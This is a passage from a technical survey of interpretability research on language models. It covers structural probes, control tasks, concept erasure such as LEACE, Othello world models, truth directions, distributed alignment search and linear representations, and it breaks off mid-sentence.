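Take the sentence "She quickly left", in which "she" and "quickly" both attach to "left". Suppose the hidden states are (1, 0, 0) for "she", (0, 1, 2) for "quickly" and (0, 0, 4) for "left", where the third number just tracks position in the sentence. Let $B$ keep the first two numbers and drop the third:

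| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | After $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| she, quickly | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| quickly, left | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| she, left | 1 | 17 | 1 |

To recover a tree, we connect the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and skip any connection that would close a loop. This gives the correct tree when we use the transformed distances, but the original distances give an incorrect chain in word order.

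Squaring the distances matters. After the transformation, the two links meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between "she" and "quickly" is 1 + 1 = 2. This would work for a tree of any shape if every link had its own perpendicular direction. Unsquared distances would fail for any head with three or more dependents, because each pair of dependents would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the head.

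In practice $B$ is unknown, so Hewitt and Manning fitted it by minimising the average gap between tree distance and squared distance, over all pairs of words in sentences that linguists had parsed by hand. The same matrix has to work for every sentence. A second probe recovers the direction of the links by making the squared length of $Bh$ match a word's distance from the top of the tree. In the example, "left" has length 0 and the other two words have length 1, so "left" is the head.

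On new sentences the distance probe gave these results:

| Vectors | Correct links (%) | Rank correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| none (link each word to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| the same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| the same, passed through an untrained recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
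| BERT (larger version), layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The untrained network is the most informative baseline, because it has ELMo's word vectors and a layer of the same size but has learned nothing about context. The probe scores 17 points higher on the trained layer. It also needs few dimensions. Its accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 to 128 rows, although each hidden state has 1,024 dimensions.

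*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) reports that a parser with the same kind of matrix recovered more links than the structural probe in seven languages. The parser's matrix is trained to get the links right, while the structural probe has to fit every distance in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning had expected stronger methods to do better, and wanted a probe that tests one strict hypothesis about shape. But according to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), the main difference between a syntactic probe and a parser is how the researcher intends to use it.

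### Angles as grammatical relations

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same pattern of links between words, so distances cannot distinguish them. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the offset between two linked words contains the missing information. In their *polar probe*, the length of the transformed offset shows whether a link exists, and its direction shows the type.

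The probe fits one matrix to two goals at once. The first is the structural probe's goal, and the second is to make the cosine between two transformed offsets 1 if the links are of the same type and 0 if not. In "She quickly left", the offset from "left" to "she" is (1, 0) and the offset from "left" to "quickly" is (0, 1), so the subject and the adverb already have perpendicular directions. To classify a new link, the probe finds the type whose combined offset from the training data is most nearly parallel to the new link's offset. The sign of the cosine then shows which word is the head.

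The two goals can conflict. In "big red car", both adjectives attach to "car" by the same type of link. If their offsets from "car" are identical, "big" and "red" are at the same point, even though they are two links apart in the tree. The conflict seems to have little effect, since the polar probe found links about as well as the structural probe did.

Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type have a higher cosine than two links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and the raw hidden states 80%. The raw states probably do well because words of the same part of speech cluster together, so offsets from verbs to nouns tend to be similar. A polar probe fitted to an untrained model scored 50%. The polar probe did best at layer 16 in all three models they compared, where it got the link, its direction and its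 type right for 70.2% of links in BERT, 62.9% in Llama 2 and 60.6% in Mistral. All the sentences were in English.

### Random labels as a control

All these probes learn from labelled examples, so part of their success may come from this training rather than from the hidden states. For example, most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word from its hidden state could memorise one tag per word without using any grammatical information the model has computed.

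Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 as the real task, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Chef" might be a preposition throughout. The only way to succeed is to recognise the word and remember its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For ELMo's first layer they found:

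| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points better than the linear probe at predicting real tags and 21.6 points better at memorising random ones. When the task was to find each word's head, an MLP of this size scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

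Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe tags words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may score higher only because individual words are easier to identify from it. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

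However, low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the same work suggested otherwise. Hidden states can help with the control task even though its labels are random, because they make words easy to identify. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers.

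### The cost of a description

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both a probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9, compared with 5.5 bits when the probe gives 45 tags equal probability.

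Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must include the cost of giving him one. In the *online code*, Alice sends a small first block of $n_1$ labels without any model. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels, the total is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{B} \text{cost}(b),$$

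where $B$ is now the number of blocks and $\text{cost}(b)$ is the number of bits needed to send block $b$ with a probe trained on all the blocks before it. The total is small if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. A second method, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly.

For ELMo's embedding layer, the online code needed 173 kilobits for the real part-of-speech tags and 302 for the random ones. For the first layer above it, the code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the embedding layer encodes nothing about parts of speech, because it was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The variational method also removes units that a probe does not need. For the embedding layer, it cut two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214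 and 137 for the random ones.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy changed with the random numbers used to start training, but their ranking by description length did not. Description length was not always reliable, however. For coreference at the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for a network with random weights than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 kilobits).

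### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the whole enterprise. They define what a hidden state $R$ reveals about a label $T$ as *mutual information*,

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once we know the hidden state. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ alone, and no computation can add information about the label, so

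$$I(T;S)\;\ge\;I\big(T;\text{BERT}(S)\big).$$

If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one could in principle recover a sentence from its hidden states, so BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same would be true of an untrained network that gives different sentences different hidden states. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English, and we would learn nothing about BERT from it.

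On this view, it makes no difference whether the hidden states encode a property or the probe has learned the task, and researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues did so for eleven languages, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. The probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText in only five languages. In English, the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For types of grammatical link, they extracted more from BERT in every language, but never by more than about 12%. Some of the measured part-of-speech gains were negative, which is impossible for the true gains, so even these strong probes were limited by their training data.

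The reply is that ease of extraction matters. An encrypted book contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. A model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract. Each attention or MLP step starts by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, so it can pick up a property that lies along a direction far more easily than one that takes a long computation to recover. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. Description length is one such definition, though its value still depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data.

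I find the reply convincing as a defence of simple probes, but it changes what they measure.

 A score then indicates how easily one kind of probe can recover a property, and not how much information is there.

### Checks in recent studies

Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original version, which assigns each word one random part of speech. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) follows twelve properties through the training of two Pythia models and uses selectivity to measure whether a probe can read each one. For properties that concern two or three successive tokens, such as how likely a token is after the one before it, the control gives each pair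 or triple of tokens its own random value.

Other studies adapt the control to other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run of the model will succeed. Copying works more often for states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

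Some controls are much weaker than they look. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, gives each multiple-choice question a random answer letter. Memorising the letter for one question doesn't help a probe with another, so its control score on new questions should stay near chance however large the probe is. Selectivity is then roughly the probe's accuracy above chance on the real task. Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding because words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences, so a probe can raise its control score by memorising their labels.

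*Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) uses difficult examples instead of random labels. Its probes must distinguish a construction like "day to day" from similar-looking phrases and from versions with scrambled word order. Description-length probes remain in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

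### What a high score licenses

A high score on new examples shows that a particular kind of probe, trained on a given number of examples, can predict a given label from the hidden states at one layer on similar text. Attributing the result to the model's training requires a comparison with an untrained network. For parts of speech, the difference in accuracy is small. A linear probe scores 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% on the untrained network that Hewitt and Manning used as a baseline, although its selectivity is also higher on the trained layer (26.0 against 20.6). The evidence that training matters is stronger for parse trees, because the gap there is 17 points.

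To support a claim about shape, a probe must fail unless that shape is at least approximately present. The structural probe meets this condition better than an MLP does, and its score is best read as a measure of fit. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits structural probes throughout the residual stream and interprets the score for each type of link as a measure of how legible that link is in the hidden states. The same limits apply to later work that uses linear probes to read dates and places from hidden states.

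A low score supports a weaker conclusion than a high one, because the property may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect. Researchers test separately whether the model uses the property, by erasing it from the hidden states and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

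## Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds, 2020 to 2026

The simplest way to erase a property from a model's hidden states is to take the direction $v$ that a linear probe has found, scale it to length 1, and subtract each hidden state's component along it:

$$h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v .$$

Afterwards $v\cdot h'=0$ for every hidden state, so this probe gives the same answer for all of them. A different probe may still succeed.

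### Erasing a concept

Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and encode two things about a statement: whether it is true, and which of two topics it is about. Truth contributes (1, 0) and falsehood (−1, 0). Topic A contributes (2, 2) and topic B (−2, −2). A linear probe with the direction (1, −1) separates true from false perfectly, because the first number minus the second is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Here are three ways to erase truth:

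| Statement | Hidden state | Probe's direction removed | Difference of means removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, topic A | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| true, topic B | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| false, topic A | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| false, topic B | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |

After the probe's direction is removed, a new linear probe can still get three of the four statements right. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains another probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. In this example, a second round would remove the only remaining direction, and with it the information about the topic.

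Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe vectors to remove gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at recognising words with a male or female bias fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small MLP still reached 85.0%, so INLP protects only against linear probes.

The fourth column suggests a shortcut. Subtracting the average false state from the average true one gives (2, 0), and removing that one direction makes the states of true and false statements identical. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

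Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works: a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same average vector. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a concept with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. LEACE then amounts to

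$$h' = h-\frac{a\cdot(h-\mu)}{a\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad a=\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

It measures the concept along one direction, $a$, and moves the hidden state along another, $\delta$. In the example, $a$ is parallel to the probe's direction, (1, −1), and $\delta$ is (2, 0). The result is exactly the topic's contribution, (2, 2) or (−2, −2). *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the simpler method of removing the component along a steering direction is a special case of this one, for vectors that average zero and vary equally and independently along every axis.

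Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can still differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier might still recover gender among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) treats this leakage within groups as a separate problem from erasure over the whole dataset.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to erase six properties from the last layer of BERT's smaller version, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so accuracy started at 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

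| Property erased | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, property erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
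| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. A probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing this information did not worsen the model's predictions. This result applies only to the last step, from the final hidden state to the output. When the word was hidden and BERT had to guess it, erasing phrase boundaries from layers 5 to 7 reduced accuracy.

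Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not track importance, since the rank correlation between the two was close to zero. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because damage always increased with the number of directions removed and so partly measures how much was removed. The damage beyond that of the random control has a rank correlation of about 0.58 with probe accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation.

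The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more informative than the total number. When the word was hidden, erasing information about the twelve parts of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the erasure. This is what we would expect if BERT uses parts of speech to decide what kind of word fits.

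Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions but left some of the information behind. LEACE removed only 17, because the average representations of 18 tags can differ in at most 17 independent directions. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so results from INLP could be wrong about where the model uses part-of-speech information as well as how much it uses it.

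They also erased parts of speech from every layer of several larger models. In the original seven-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 a model would get by using only word frequencies. The model depends on linearly encoded parts of speech, but the cruder method would have greatly exaggerated that dependence.

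### A board game inside a transformer

Erasure can show that predictions get worse. A more demanding test changes a concept to a different value and checks whether the output changes to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours across the board.

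"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3", and never the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, was wrong only 0.02% of the time.

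Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27% or more on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to as little as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. These results suggested that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

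To test whether the model uses this board, they edited one square at a time. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, so they changed the hidden state $h$ in small steps that made the probe's output closer to the desired board $B'$:

$$h \leftarrow h-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}\big(\text{probe}(h),B'\big)}{\partial h} .$$

They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise pick up the old board from unedited states. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every wrong or missing move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model can't have been recalling those positions from training.

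Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same model and changed the labels. They classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| with a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
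| linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A short calculation explains the jump. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $p$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $m p=1$ and white when $m p=-1$. If $m$ and $p$ are the axes of a plot, the black cases are at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases are at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is partly why Li and colleagues' probe succeeded.

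With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a direction to its hidden states. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the earlier method, and adding the "empty" direction left 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version.

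Whether the model's representation of the board looked linear or nonlinear thus depended on the labels the researchers chose. Black and white are natural categories for a person watching the game, but the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each. Nanda and colleagues compare this to a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. One could describe the stored value as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared.

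Their experiments also show that the model uses the board without depending on it entirely. In the second half of the game, the correct list of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Editing the board still works in this half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways to find legal moves, or that later layers use the board to refine a quick first guess.

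### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied similar methods to ordinary language in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words through three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model might store a statement's truth. They asked the model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing states at the end of the statement, including the one at the full stop, moved the answer towards "true". They trained their probes on states from the full stop.

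In the two larger models, probes trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The two subjects share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have found something fairly general.

The direction separating true from false statements was not equally general in every model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so this feature would correlate with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in statements like "Paris is not in France". Training a probe on both statements and their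 opposites should make such a feature less useful for telling true from false, and this training did improve transfer.

They also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text rather than true text. In negated translations, true statements tended to be less likely than false ones, with a correlation of −0.89 between a statement's truth and the probability the 70-billion-parameter model gave it. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones on datasets of this kind.

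To test use, they added a probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the answer moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement as confidently as a real true one, or the reverse. They compared logistic regression, the usual trained linear probe, with the plain difference between the average true and average false states. All the tests used Spanish translations:

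| Trained on | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities and negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

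The difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across the four training sets of true and false statements, although the probes classified the translations about equally well. Its advantage was large in the 13-billion-parameter model and often small in the 70-billion-parameter one.

The example of truth and topic shows how this can happen. A trained classifier uses the direction (1, −1) because it cancels the influence of topic. Adding (1, −1) to the average false statement gives it the same probe score as the average true one, but it moves a false statement about topic A from (1, 2) to (2, 1), where no true statement lies. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), moves that statement to (3, 2), where the true statements about topic A are. The best direction for detecting a concept is therefore not always the best one for changing it, which is also why LEACE needs both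 $a$ and $\delta$.

One control weakens the claim that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also took the difference of means between likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. In the 13-billion model, this direction scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it classified statements poorly. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so an intervention on them can't distinguish the two. Negated translations would have been a better test. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

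### Distributed alignment search

These experiments take a direction from a probe and then test its effect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses the effect to guide the search. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, then uses DAS to look for the part of the hidden state that has the same effect as each variable.

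In this test, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, and copy part of the source's hidden state into the base's. They then check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm gives when they copy the corresponding variable.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "and". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates the pair by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first input from source to base turns the base into (1, 1), so the output should be "true". But copying the first hidden number gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The copy fails because the network encodes each input along a rotated direction, not in a single hidden number. If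 we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate again, we get (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. For hidden states $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$, the edited state is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts only $R$, so that the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. The score is the proportion of swaps that match. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates a variable needs.

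Geiger and colleagues tested a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or neither does. DAS found parts of the hidden state that behaved like "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" in up to 100% of swaps. The best search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%, with chance at about 50%.

A perfect score can still be misleading about what a model stores. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a part that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word implies the second", as taxi implies vehicle. A second search split this part into pieces that stored the identities of the two words, with a score of up to 98%. The model had apparently stored both words but not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the matching network gave 51%, so that network seems to store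 the relation itself.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks. DAS scored at chance on small ones, but higher when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. With enough random structure to search through, DAS can find some that produces the desired output.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described one way such a search can go wrong. Suppose one direction in a hidden layer varies with the concept, but later layers ignore it. A second direction is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value for every input. As a pair, the two values are (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B.

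Now swap along the diagonal between the two directions, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ for A and $-1/\sqrt2$ for B, so copying it from A into B adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$:

$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The dormant value has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if B had A's value of the concept. Swapping either direction alone would not have done this, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 for both A and B.

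Makelov and colleagues argue that such pairs are common inside MLP layers. The hidden part of an MLP usually has many more dimensions than the residual stream it writes to, so the output matrix discards many directions. In a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry a name's position, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. The same mechanism could explain why a method for editing facts in a model's weights works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the residual stream less vulnerable to this problem, and confirmed one direction there with further tests of how the model used it.

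In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The first objection is reasonable, because a direction that a model uses will often include a part that has no effect on later layers. But removing that part and repeating the swap gives a check, also suggested by the algebra, that does not depend on the definition. The effect should persist if the two inputs differ along the direction that remains. In the example above, the effect disappears.

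### Maps without limits

DAS uses rotations, but the theory behind it, causal abstraction, permits any invertible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. Roughly, if every input produces a different hidden state, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table that assigns each state the values the algorithm would have computed. With an unrestricted map, then, even a perfect intervention score is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Pimentel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about probes.

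Restricting the map to rotations avoids this problem only by assuming that models encode variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations, but that nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The lack of such a finding only weakly supports the assumption, since most searches have used linear maps. The Othello results also suggest that a better choice of variables can sometimes make a nonlinear map unnecessary.

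### What counts as evidence of use

An intervention is good evidence that a model uses a concept if it changes the output in the particular way the researcher predicted. The Othello edits are convincing because each one implies a specific new list of legal moves, which a random edit would be very unlikely to produce. A fall in accuracy is much weaker evidence, and needs at least a comparison with random edits of the same size.

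The researcher should choose the kind of map in advance, test it on inputs not used to find it, and run the same search on an untrained network. Some test inputs should separate the concept from others it could be confused with, as negation separates truth from probability. The edited part of the hidden state should also vary with the concept in ordinary text, and later layers should respond to that variation. Otherwise, the edit may have activated a pathway that the model never uses on its own.

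A failed intervention is harder to interpret because later layers may restore the concept from unedited states, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer, as an Othello-playing model seems to have late in the game.

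## Concepts as directions, 2022 to 2026

Offsets between word vectors, linear probes and added vectors all treat a concept as a direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* turns that practice into a general claim: language models represent high-level concepts, such as a person's gender or the language of a text, as directions in space. Park and colleagues point out that "linear" has had at least three meanings in this claim:

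| Meaning | What it implies for gender |
|---|---|
| shared offset | queen − king, woman − man and similar differences point the same way |
| linear readout | a linear probe can read the gender of the next word from the hidden state |
| steering vector | adding one vector to the hidden state changes the gender and nothing else |

None of these obviously implies the others. In the earlier example of truth and topic, the best direction for detecting truth differed from the best one for changing it.

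### Readout and steering

To connect the three meanings, Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays the same. They consider only concepts with two values, and specify each one by pairs of words such as king and queen. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Gender and language are separable, because king, queen, roi and reine cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

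A concept $W$ has an output-side direction $\bar u_W$ if all its word pairs have parallel offsets in the unembedding:

$$u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}=\alpha\,\bar u_W,\qquad \alpha>0 ,$$

where $\alpha$ may differ from pair to pair. This direction is automatically a linear readout, because the log odds of queen against king, $h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})$, equal $\alpha\,h\cdot\bar u_W$. The position of the hidden state $h$ along $\bar u_W$ therefore determines the odds. A trained probe may find a different direction. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could rely partly on the language, but the offset from king to queen would not include that correlation.

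The context-side direction $\bar h_W$ comes from pairs of texts, such as one about "he" and one about "she". The difference between their hidden states must make the concept more likely and leave every separable concept $Z$ alone. Park and colleagues prove that this amounts to two conditions:

$$\bar h_W\cdot\bar u_W>0,\qquad \bar h_W\cdot\bar u_Z=0 .$$

So $\bar h_W$ is a steering vector. If we add $c\,\bar h_W$ to the hidden state, the odds of queen against king rise with $c$. The odds of roi against king don't change, because they depend on $(h+c\,\bar h_W)\cdot\bar u_Z$, which equals $h\cdot\bar u_Z$ for every $c$.

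### Angles that training leaves open

So far nothing requires the directions for gender and language to be perpendicular to each other. Suppose that word vectors have two numbers, with gender along (1, 0) and language along (0, 1), and that the current hidden state is (2, 1). Now add the second number of every word vector to its first, and subtract the first number of every hidden state from its second:

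| Word | Original vector | Score with hidden state (2, 1) | Changed vector | Score with hidden state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| reine | (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | 3 |

The scores are identical, so every output probability is too. But the direction for language is now (1, 1), and its cosine with gender has gone from 0 to 0.71. In general, for any invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $\beta$, the change

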